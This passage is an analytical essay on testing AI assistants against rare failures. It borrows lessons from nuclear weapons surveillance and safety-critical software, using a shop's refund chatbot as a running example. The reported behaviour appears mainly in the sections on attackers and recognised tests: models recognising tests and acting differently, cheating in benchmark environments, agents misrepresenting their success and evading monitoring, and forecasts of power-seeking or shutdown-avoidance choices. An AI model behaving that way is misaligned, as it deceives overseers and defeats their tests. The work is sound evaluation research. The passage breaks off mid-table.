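Weapons programmes schedule tests mainly by calendar time because weapons usually age slowly. A warhead tested last year is probably in much the same condition today, so the old result is still somewhat useful. However, the Sandia paper *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items* warns that counting early tests can hide defects that appear later, such as tiny gaps that slowly form in the metal of an electrical circuit. The circuit works normally until the gaps cut it, so years of successful tests don't reveal the problem. Because some defects also develop quickly, the paper recommends regular sampling, especially where a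 failure would be serious.

A software update is a more extreme case, because it can make earlier test results irrelevant overnight. A fixed testing schedule alone would often be too slow. If the shop graded a large sample on the first of each month and the provider changed the model on the second, customers would use an untested configuration for four weeks. The shop therefore needs to test after known changes, but it also needs scheduled tests to catch silent updates and shifts in what customers ask.

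After a known change, or an alarm from the shop's monitoring of the endpoint, the shop can use Wald's test to decide, with as little grading as possible, whether the new configuration is acceptable. At two minutes per conversation, clearing an assistant that still fails 1% of the time would take about ten hours of grading on average. Between changes, the shop can run the cumulative sum on the 50 conversations a day. This is better than grading 350 every Monday, because with weekly grading a change on a Tuesday would go unnoticed for at least six days.

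After a change, the shop should restart Wald's test from zero, along with its count of clean conversations. It can let the cumulative sum carry over, because that score contains no credit for past success. If the score stood at 4 before an update, resetting it would discard a warning about a fault that the update may not have fixed.

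## Failures too rare for a sample to show

The furniture shop's cumulative sum detects a rise in failures from 1% to 3% in about a week, because failures at those rates appear regularly in 50 graded conversations a day. Some failures are unacceptable even at rates thousands of times lower. A flight computer has to run for millions of flying hours without failing, and a chatbot that answers a million people a day shouldn't give anyone working instructions for a nerve agent. A sample of practical size would almost never contain such a failure, whether or not its true rate was acceptable.

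### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Civil airliners are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this rule formally excluded software faults but consider the figure reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

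In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. The table shows how long testers should expect to wait for one failure.

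| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The shortest possible test ends at the first failure, and it carries a large risk of a wrong verdict. By the zero-failure formula, a test would have to run about three times as long without a failure to rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

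Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior (a set of beliefs held before the test) and updates it with the results. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving a million.

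Taking into account the tester's prior belief about the system's reliability helps less than one might hope. Suppose the tester wants to conclude, after the same 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In the two examples that Littlewood and Strigini calculate, the tester must have put that chance at 46% or 50% before the test began, so the test itself contributed almost nothing to the conclusion.

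### Attempts to shorten the test

Engineers could fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs to meet the requirement. The trend reaches that rate after 23 repairs, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear. Frequent faults appear early, so each later one takes longer to find.

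Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output, but this helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would have.

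Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a program makes one decision a day and testers can run each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. They do not think this helps with flight computers, which make many decisions a second. It might help with some AI systems, because software is easy to copy, and a thousand copies could finish the same 420 million test runs in about 12 hours.

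Grading the answers at two minutes each would then take one person almost 1,600 years without a break. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted. If a grading model cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, more tests will not reveal it.

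They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from a British defence laboratory, that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

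Another response is to require less reliability from the software, a possibility Bishop raises in the title of *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection adds a separate safety mechanism. If that mechanism fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the software, both fail together once in 10 million. Engineers can test each one separately in a reasonable time. The furniture shop could do the same by having ordinary code refuse any refund larger than the price of the order, whatever the assistant decides.

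### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. But Bayesian methods normally need a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

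Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Standard statistics require 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that a car does at least as well. Now suppose its makers are already 90% sure that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% on a car only just worse than a human. After n miles without a fatality,

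odds that the car is safe enough = 9 × exp((p − ε) × n)

where p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles. If the makers are only 10% sure at the start, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million miles, more than under the standard method.

A strong prior therefore cuts the test to a quarter, a valuable reduction but far short of the thousandfold one that flight software would need. The prior also needs justification, which for a car might come from a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify by conventional means. The shop's cap on refunds could justify a strong prior about overpayments, but nothing comparable justifies one about everything a language model might write.

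Changing the system removes much of the benefit. Suppose the old version of the car has driven its 69 million clean miles and the makers release an update. If they are 99% sure that the update is no less safe, they need another 19 million miles. If they are 80% sure, they need about 170 million. Companies that update an AI system every few weeks would struggle to use the method for very rare failures.

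In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered a program that must have a 99% chance of handling all of its next 46 requests correctly. An assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure. Under the conservative method, which makes weaker assumptions, the assessor needs between 39,000 and 47,000. With some starting beliefs, a single failure means the assessor can never conclude that the program meets the target, however many successes follow.

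The level of detail in the records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the same two researchers studied a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. If the log counts the monitor's mistakes but doesn't separate false alarms from missed hazards, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. The shop should likewise record wrong payments and wrong refusals separately.

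### How weapons laboratories measure margin

The weapons laboratories cannot explode warheads to count failures, so they measure margin, the distance between normal performance and the point of failure. Suppose a spark has to ignite another part. A pass-or-fail test shows only that the part ignited. Measuring the spark's energy and the energy the part needs shows how close the part came to not igniting.

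Raboin, whose Livermore guide explains the method, divides the margin by the uncertainty to get a confidence factor:

confidence factor = (μ_N − μ_T) / √(σ_N² + σ_T²)

Here μ_N is the mean performance and μ_T is the mean of the threshold below which the part fails. Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how much the quantity varies or how uncertain engineers are about it. In Raboin's example, the mean performance is 8, the mean threshold is 3, and both standard deviations are 1. The margin is 5 and the combined uncertainty is √2, or about 1.41, so the confidence factor is 5 / √2, or about 3.54.

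Raboin treats a factor above 3 as high confidence and one below 2 as lower confidence. When the factor is below 2, engineers should study the margin and uncertainty in more detail, since a revised estimate could push the factor below 1.

The method is appealing because it needs so few tests. If performance and threshold both follow bell curves, a factor of 3.54 corresponds to about one failure in 5,000. Showing a rate that low by counting failures, with 90% confidence, would take about 11,000 tests without a failure. But the estimate depends heavily on the bell curves. For the same means and standard deviations, a standard inequality that makes no assumption about the curves' shape guarantees only a failure rate below about 7%.

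The guide has several rules to keep the factor from being misleading. Engineers calculate it for the worst conditions the weapon should meet, such as the coldest temperature. They measure a quantity close to the cause of failure, which for a part that might break is usually the stress in the material rather than the load on it. They also err on the high side when estimating uncertainty, which is harder to establish than margin. Even so, each factor covers only one of the many ways a weapon can fail.

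### Defects that a good margin does not reveal

The Sandia paper *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items* explains when measuring margin works. It classifies defects by how the faulty units compare with the rest. The table's last column adds hypothetical counterparts in the shop's assistant.

| Defect | How it appears in weapons | A counterpart in the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
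| Quality defect | Most units work well, but a few fail completely | The refund tool pays twice for orders placed on 29 February |
| Margin defect | Performance varies from unit to unit, and the weakest fall short | The model only slightly prefers the correct refusal, so a rewording tips it into paying |
| Latent quality defect | A unit works normally for years, then suddenly stops | Order lookup works until order numbers reach seven digits |

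A margin defect is the easiest kind to find with few samples, because measurements of good units also help testers estimate how many units are weak. If the true average is six standard deviations above the requirement, five measurements can be enough to show with 90% confidence that fewer than 2% of units fall short. Testers who only count passes and failures need about 50 tests to show the same thing with 60% confidence.

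Measuring the good units does not help estimate how many others have a quality defect, such as a broken wire in a circuit. The paper reports that quality defects "overwhelmingly predominate" in certain classes of complex systems, which makes sense because designers work hard to give every part a large margin. It therefore warns engineers against testing fewer units just because the margins look good. They should calculate the sample size needed for each kind of defect and generally use the larger one.

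Latent defects are also a problem for forecasts. Another Sandia report, *Reliability Degradation Due to Stockpile Aging*, urges "great skepticism" about predictions that assume a constant failure rate in storage, because materials change with time.

Whether a failure looks sudden or gradual depends partly on what engineers measure. A gap growing inside a metal connection looks like a sudden failure if they test only whether current flows, but they could watch the margin shrink if they measured the gap. Engineers can't measure everything, though, and they often learn which quantity to watch only after a unit has failed.

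### A possible margin for language models

Testers of an AI system would need to measure a quantity that shows the system getting closer to failure before any failure happens. One candidate is the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a particular request. If that probability is one in 10,000 for one request and one in a billion for another, the model will almost certainly pass a single test of either, but it is much closer to failing on the first.

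Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of requests, such as 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. Researchers can calculate it from the model's token probabilities or sample many answers to the same request.
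2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity. The highest score in 1,000 requests, for example, has a rarity of about one in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to find the score expected for the worst of 100,000 requests, and convert it back into a probability.

A straight line in these units means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the factor is one half, and the worst of 100 requests has −ln p = 16. The table shows how quickly the danger would then grow.

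| Number of requests | −ln p of the worst request | Chance of a bad answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A company that tested 1,000 requests once each would probably see no failures, but among 100,000 requests it should expect at least one that often produces a bad answer. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which counts bad answers, is not expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A forecast of this kind could in principle cover rarer behaviour.

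### How far the forecasts reach

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit a harmful output. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

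The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, so some of the rest must have been much further off. Larger samples improved accuracy, and 86% of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict results for 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

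For safety, the direction of the error matters more than its size. The method forecast too low a risk less often than the simpler one (34% of cases, compared with 72%), but a company that relied on it would still have been falsely reassured in about a third of cases.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The result is encouraging because an outside attacker sees complete answers, not token probabilities. However, the method required a lot of sampling, with at least 100 answers per request.

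The method also worked to some extent without hostile users. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, then asked multiple-choice questions that offered the model a chance to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Using samples in which the model never chose the bad option, they tried to forecast how often a system prompt would lead it to do so. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method. Answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what an agent would do with real tools.

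The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times as many requests as the sample. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion would cover six. Jones and colleagues think the line would hold, because six orders of magnitude is only moderately longer on a logarithmic plot, but they did not test this. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask, and people deliberately trying to provoke failures do not choose their requests at random.

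### Why the step is weaker than in weapons

Weapons engineers have a physical reason to expect a margin to behave predictably. A chemist who measures the stabiliser in a propellant knows what it does and why the propellant becomes unsafe without it. Language models have no agreed theory of this kind. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives a reason to expect the straight line, but only far enough into the tail of the distribution, and ten scores are too few to establish that the sample has reached it.

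A model also has no single quantity that falls as it approaches failure. Each kind of failure, such as leaking a customer's address or paying a false claim, has its own probability, and someone has to think of the failure before measuring it. Nobody would have measured the probability of "calculator hacking", for example, before the audit of GPT-5.1 discovered it.

Small changes can also have large effects in software. A metal part behaves almost the same at 20 °C as at 21 °C, so engineers can test it at a few temperatures and infer how it behaves at those in between. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity and fails because of particular combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too high. Language models are smoother than conventional programs in one respect, since their output probabilities can change gradually. But in tests by Rabanser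 and colleagues, rewording an instruction without changing its meaning made some models much less reliable.

A forecast can completely miss a fault like the double refunds for orders dated 29 February. If orders are spread evenly over the calendar, about one refund request in 1,461 concerns such an order, and a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 50% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the shop would fit its line to ten ordinary requests, whose probabilities do not reflect the fault. The fault is like Sandia's quality defect, and extrapolating further does not make it easier to find.

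A forecast of frequent failures is therefore a good reason for the shop to investigate before they happen, even if the number is off by a factor of ten, but a forecast of very few failures is only weak evidence of safety.

Ordinary sampling remains the cheapest way to catch common failures. A random sample of 22 conversations, like one of 22 warheads, has a 90% chance of revealing a failure that affects one in ten. A sample of 300 clean conversations rules out a 1% failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a manager with no other evidence should expect an even chance of at least one failure in the next 300 conversations, which the shop handles in about seven hours. The manager should report the failure rate as "below 1%" and keep a human check on any action where a single mistake would be unacceptable.

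## Attackers, and models that recognise a test

Random sampling of stockpiled shells relies on soldiers not seeking out duds, and on a shell working or failing regardless of whether anyone is testing it. Neither condition is certain to hold for an AI assistant, because some users search for failures on purpose and some models can tell a test from a real request.

### Users who search for a failure

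Suppose the furniture shop's assistant wrongly pays one refund request in 10,000. An honest customer will hardly ever see this, but a cheat can resend a false claim after every refusal. If each attempt has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of success, the zero-failure formula gives a 9.5% chance of at least one payment in 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance in 10,000. A simple script could make 10,000 attempts in a day.

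A cheat who learns from the refusals needs far fewer attempts. Suppose each rewording doubles the chance of success, because the cheat keeps whatever seemed to work best last time. The 13th attempt then has a 41% chance, and the chance of at least one payment in the 13 attempts is 62%. In this example, 13 refined attempts are about as likely to succeed as 10,000 identical ones. The doubling is invented, and real attackers may learn faster or slower.

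An average can also hide large differences between requests. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every request has that chance of going wrong, or that one request in 5,000 has a wording that makes the system fail half the time and the others never fail. The shop should expect one failure in 10,000 randomly chosen requests in either case. But a cheat needs about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of payment in the first case, and only one in the second if they know the wording.

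Random sampling estimates only the average chance of failure. Adversarial testing, in which skilled people or programs try to make the system fail, looks for the worst case, the highest chance of failure on any single request.

A clean random sample puts an upper limit on the average, while a successful attack puts a lower limit on the worst case, since a better attacker might find something worse. If the shop's testers find nothing in a week, they have learned roughly what a week of their effort can achieve, so they should report how long they tried and with what tools.

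The worst case can also raise the average. If someone posts a wording that works 30% of the time, and 1% of refund requests start to use it, the overall rate of wrong payments rises from 0.01% to about 0.31%. The shop could not have predicted this from its old sample.

### Why the results must stay separate

The shop can grade a random sample every day and have testers attack the assistant after each change of configuration. A failure in the sample gives the testers a starting point, and after a successful attack the shop can search its logs to see whether any customers have used the same attack. In an account of its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI describes building adversarial tests from failures it had seen in use. It reports that improving on those tests made the models safer in production, though this is the company's own assessment.

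Pooling the two sets of results would produce a meaningless failure rate, because it would depend on how many attacks the testers made. Suppose the shop finds one failure in 10,000 random requests, while its testers succeed in 60 of 200 attacks. The pooled failure rate is 61 / 10,200, or 0.6%. If the testers make 400 attacks with the same success rate, it rises to 1.2%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The shop can weight damage claims in a stratified sample, but it can't weight attacks the same way because it doesn't know what share of its traffic they represent.

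Williams and colleagues tried to convert adversarial scores into real rates for the OpenAI models they studied. For each kind of forbidden content, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' scores on "challenging prompts" to their rates in production, then used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. Replaying ordinary conversations gave a better forecast in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8 of 9 before the team corrected an error that had put the challenging prompts at a disadvantage. The conversion therefore had some value, but a line fitted to three models is a fragile basis for a forecast.

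### How often a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in real conversations, in replays of those conversations and in six groups of traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from real use or from an evaluation. A second monitor searched the model's private reasoning for thoughts about how others would grade or oversee it, which the researchers call metagaming.

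| Source of the transcripts | Flagged as a test when asked | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public, programming) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (public, mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private, questions) | 98.89% | 0.84% |
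| MonorepoBench (private, programming) | 99.51% | 16.91% |

The traditional tests were easy to spot largely because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the solution in a file with a certain name. Most of the real conversations that the model wrongly flagged as tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking does not reveal whether the model recognised the test while it was answering. On AIME, the model flagged almost every transcript when asked but seldom wrote about oversight while solving the problems, which suggests the difference could be large. However, it may have recognised tests without writing about them.

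The close match between replayed and real conversations is good evidence that replays look natural, at least to GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a test before release, a new model would be continuing an older model's conversations, and a perceptive enough model might notice that it had not written the earlier replies.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Simply telling a model that it is being tested may have little effect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change how often it succeeded. Telling it what the test was for changed the success rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

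All six of their models also did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave well only when someone is watching. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test measured. A recognisable test can therefore make a system look less safe than it is. For example, an assistant that mistakes a test of refund rules for a test of politeness might grant a refund it should refuse.

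Evidence from smaller models is mixed. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models. On average, the models complied 18.0% of the time. This fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. The two statements had nearly the same effect, so the models may have been reacting to any hint that the answer mattered. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons for individual models and wordings were statistically significant.

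Other researchers have altered a model's internal state instead of its instructions. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study, Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened the internal signals associated with tests. This changed how the models behaved on safety tasks, but the size and direction of the effect varied by model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

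*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a more worrying, though tentative, result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an artificial situation that tempts models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The study covered only one situation, over a couple of days, but the drop for the newer model is too large to dismiss as chance.

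Anthropic's own audits gave a similar result for a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found internal signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. The post's objection is that Anthropic barely estimates how the behaviour changed. This matters because a reader who knows only the 43% figure can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

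These results do not support using one correction for all models, so a company has to measure the effect for each new model, for example by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test.

### What recognition does to a sample

If a model recognises a share a of its tests, the failure rate in the tests is

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

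In an extreme case, an assistant never fails when it recognises a test and fails 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the measured failure rate is 0.1%. The 22 tests that give weapons engineers a 90% chance of catching a defect in 10% of a stockpile would then have a 2% chance of catching the assistant's defect. If the tests were replayed conversations, the assistant might recognise 5% of them as tests, and the chance would be 89%.

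A larger sample does not solve the problem. After 2,300 recognisable tests, the shop would probably have seen a failure or two, but it would still estimate the failure rate at about 0.1%, when the rate for customers would be about 9.5%.

### The partial parallel with telemetry

A warhead cannot recognise a test, but telemetry still makes its flight slightly different from a real one. Some test flights therefore go without telemetry and lose data on individual components. Both kinds of flight use the same limited places on test missiles. GAO reported in 1996 that the W78 had one fewer telemetry flight than planned over four years because the department gave the place to a warhead without telemetry.

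AI testers face a similar trade-off when they choose between an artificial test with a known correct answer and a real conversation that is harder to grade. Using both makes sense for the same reason it does with weapons. But added equipment affects a warhead only through physical properties such as weight and balance, which engineers can measure and try to match. A model may respond to any detail that suggests a test, and its successor may notice details the earlier model missed.

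### Drawing tests from real use

One way to make tests harder to recognise is to build them from real conversations, as Deployment Simulation does. The figures for GPT-5.2 show that this can work for ordinary chat. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute found much the same for programming when they recreated coding tasks from the institute staff's real use of Claude Code (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). Shown a real session next to a recreated one and asked to pick the test, most models did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

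The same models could still recognise scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment, which better simulation reduces, from awareness that comes from the task itself. They think the second kind may be unavoidable, because models probably don't yet do such high-stakes work in real life, so a model given that work could reasonably suspect a test.

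This leaves a gap in testing for dangerous situations, where it matters most. Ordinary traffic contains very few of them, and models can more easily recognise invented ones as tests. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of escaping detection.

### Grading real traffic afterwards

The shop can also wait until conversations with real customers have ended, then draw a sample to grade. Nothing in a conversation marks it for grading, so a model that behaved well only in graded conversations would have no way to pick them out.

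In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. Around 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

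The second finding points to a weakness in the method, because an AI system, unlike a warhead, may interfere with its own monitoring. Random sampling does not correct for this, since the missing or misleading records may be the very ones that cover the failures. The shop should keep its logs where the assistant has no permission to change them, and compare the refunds in the logs with its bank statements.

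Grading afterwards also comes too late to prevent the failures it finds. That may be tolerable for a wrong refund, but not for instructions that help someone build a weapon. This kind of grading also can't help with a model that has no users yet.

### Keeping test items secret and replacing them

Test items become less useful when their answers become public. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to tests such as BrowseComp, which measures how well models find obscure facts on the web, leak through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, where a model can come across them during a search. In some cases, Opus 4.6 also recognised the test and uncovered its protected answers, so its score on those questions was no longer evidence of skill at searching.

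Repeating similar scenarios can also make a test's results unreliable. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, which consisted of many variants of three extreme scenarios. The model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic expected that it had recognised many of the other variants without saying so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent the model's real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025).

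The furniture shop could keep 200 secret test items and replace 50 of them every quarter, so none stays in use for more than a year. To keep the results comparable, it should run the old and new items on the same configuration. If the assistant fails 3 of the 150 old items and 4 of the 50 new ones, the old items may have leaked, or the new ones may be harder. The gap may also be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 7% of the time. The shop would need several quarters of results, or more items, to be sure.

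Keeping test items secret protects the answers but does not hide that the items are tests. GPT-5.2 flagged OpenAI's two private sets about 99% of the time, almost as often as the public ones. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes going further and removing details of particular tests and oversight methods from the text that potentially dangerous models learn from. Cam acknowledges that the argument relies heavily on intuition and that experiments are still under way. Even if the removal works, a model could recognise an exam question by its form.

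A customer that rents its model has less control over the secrecy of its tests, since every item it sends passes through the provider's servers. For common requests, the shop can replay conversations from the previous month instead of relying on fixed items, so the tests are new each time. It still has to write its own tests for situations its customers have not yet produced, and a model is most likely to recognise those as tests.

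## What a failed test leads to, and who has to keep testing

Finding a fault doesn't make a product safer until somebody acts on the result. Weapons programmes have fixed procedures for this, and government auditors have reported how often the programmes fell behind. An AI company can respond much faster, but a hasty fix can introduce new faults.

### From a defect to a decision

Suppose a technician at the Pantex plant opens a warhead and finds a cracked switch. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Stockpile Surveillance Program's Significant Finding Investigations* (2001), an audit by the Energy Department's internal watchdog, describes the steps that should follow:

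1. The plant promptly notifies the laboratory responsible for that type of weapon.
2. The laboratory has 5 working days to decide whether the problem is significant.
3. If it is, the laboratory has another 45 working days to run preliminary tests and decide whether to open a full investigation.
4. Investigators find the cause, work out the effect on the stockpile and recommend a correction. Managers aimed to close each case within a year.

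The preliminary tests sometimes show that no investigation is needed. If the defect is real, testers must then estimate how many other weapons have it, and the sample allows only an imprecise estimate. If one switch in a sample of 22 is cracked, the 90% confidence interval for the share of cracked switches in the stockpile runs from about 0.2% to 20%.

Finding the cause can narrow that range. If engineers trace the crack to a single week's production of switches, factory records may show which warheads contain those switches. If the cause is the design, every warhead of that type is suspect.

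Engineers can then revise the weapon's stated reliability. In the earlier made-up example, the non-nuclear parts together had a reliability of 0.975. If an investigation shows that the firing part works only 97% of the time rather than 99.5%, that figure falls to 0.951. According to GAO, the Energy Department reports such a reduction to the Defense Department. The Energy Department may also change a process or retrofit the weapon. Only about a third of the findings that led to action between 1958 and 1996 resulted in a retrofit or major design change.

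### Investigations that ran late

The laboratories often took much longer than the rules allowed. Of the 64 investigations open in March 2001, 46 had been open for more than a year. The average for all 64 was 22 months, which overstates the length of a typical investigation because quick ones drop off the list. The average time to complete an investigation had risen from 5 months to 19 over nine years. For 43 of the 64 cases, the department could not show whether the laboratory had met the 5-day and 45-day deadlines.

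Some of the delay was technical. One official said the one-year target was based on the average time for electrical and mechanical problems, and more complex cases could not always meet it. Other delays were clerical. The Livermore laboratory asked another site for measurements and learned six months later that a computer virus had blocked the message. Los Alamos was 16 months into an investigation when it realised Pantex had not sent everything it needed for the tests.

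In the worst case, a Sandia engineer visiting Pantex found a faulty component that somebody had apparently set aside and forgotten. The investigation opened 30 months after the fault was first seen and took another 51 months.

The inspector general recommended a shared database to track every finding from notification to resolution. The furniture shop could do this with a spreadsheet that lists each confirmed failure, the configuration that produced it, the employee responsible and a date for the next decision. Without such a record, a grader could mark a refund as wrong in March, and the shop might lose money to the same mistake all summer before anyone looked into it.

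### How the Army suspends a lot

The Army stops using suspect ammunition before it knows why the ammunition malfunctioned. The Department of the Army's *The Army Ammunition Management System* (2017) requires a unit whose ammunition malfunctions to stop firing it immediately, report the problem and make sure nobody moves the debris. A civilian specialist collects the data and sends a preliminary report. The Army suspends the lot until it has decided what to do with the remaining stock.

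Lots with critical defects receive condition code J, which means "suspended". Before any ammunition leaves a depot, a specialist checks the records for suspensions and restrictions. The Army can also send a notice to every organisation in the world that stores or uses the item.

A single bad shell can lead the Army to reclassify a whole lot. One failure by itself is weak evidence about the failure rate, so the Army also relies on the lot's history. If inspectors had already recorded damp packaging and two misfires in a lot, a third misfire would be much more worrying than a first misfire in a lot with a clean record.

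Ammunition that is unsuitable for one purpose may still be good enough for another. For example, rounds fired over troops in training need a separate review, and missiles near the end of their shelf life can go to training units. If ammunition is unserviceable or permanently suspended, the storage site sends a condition report and receives instructions within 90 days. The Army may then repair the stock or destroy it.

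Suspending ammunition is probably easier than suspending warheads, because the Army often has other lots of the same shell. If a fault affected every warhead of one type, the armed forces would have few substitutes.

### What an AI operator can do

An AI operator can use most of the same responses, and it can also return to an earlier version.

| Response | Weapons | The shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
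| Suspend | Stop issuing the lot | Send all refund requests to employees |
| Restrict | Use the lot only for training | Let the assistant answer questions but not pay refunds |
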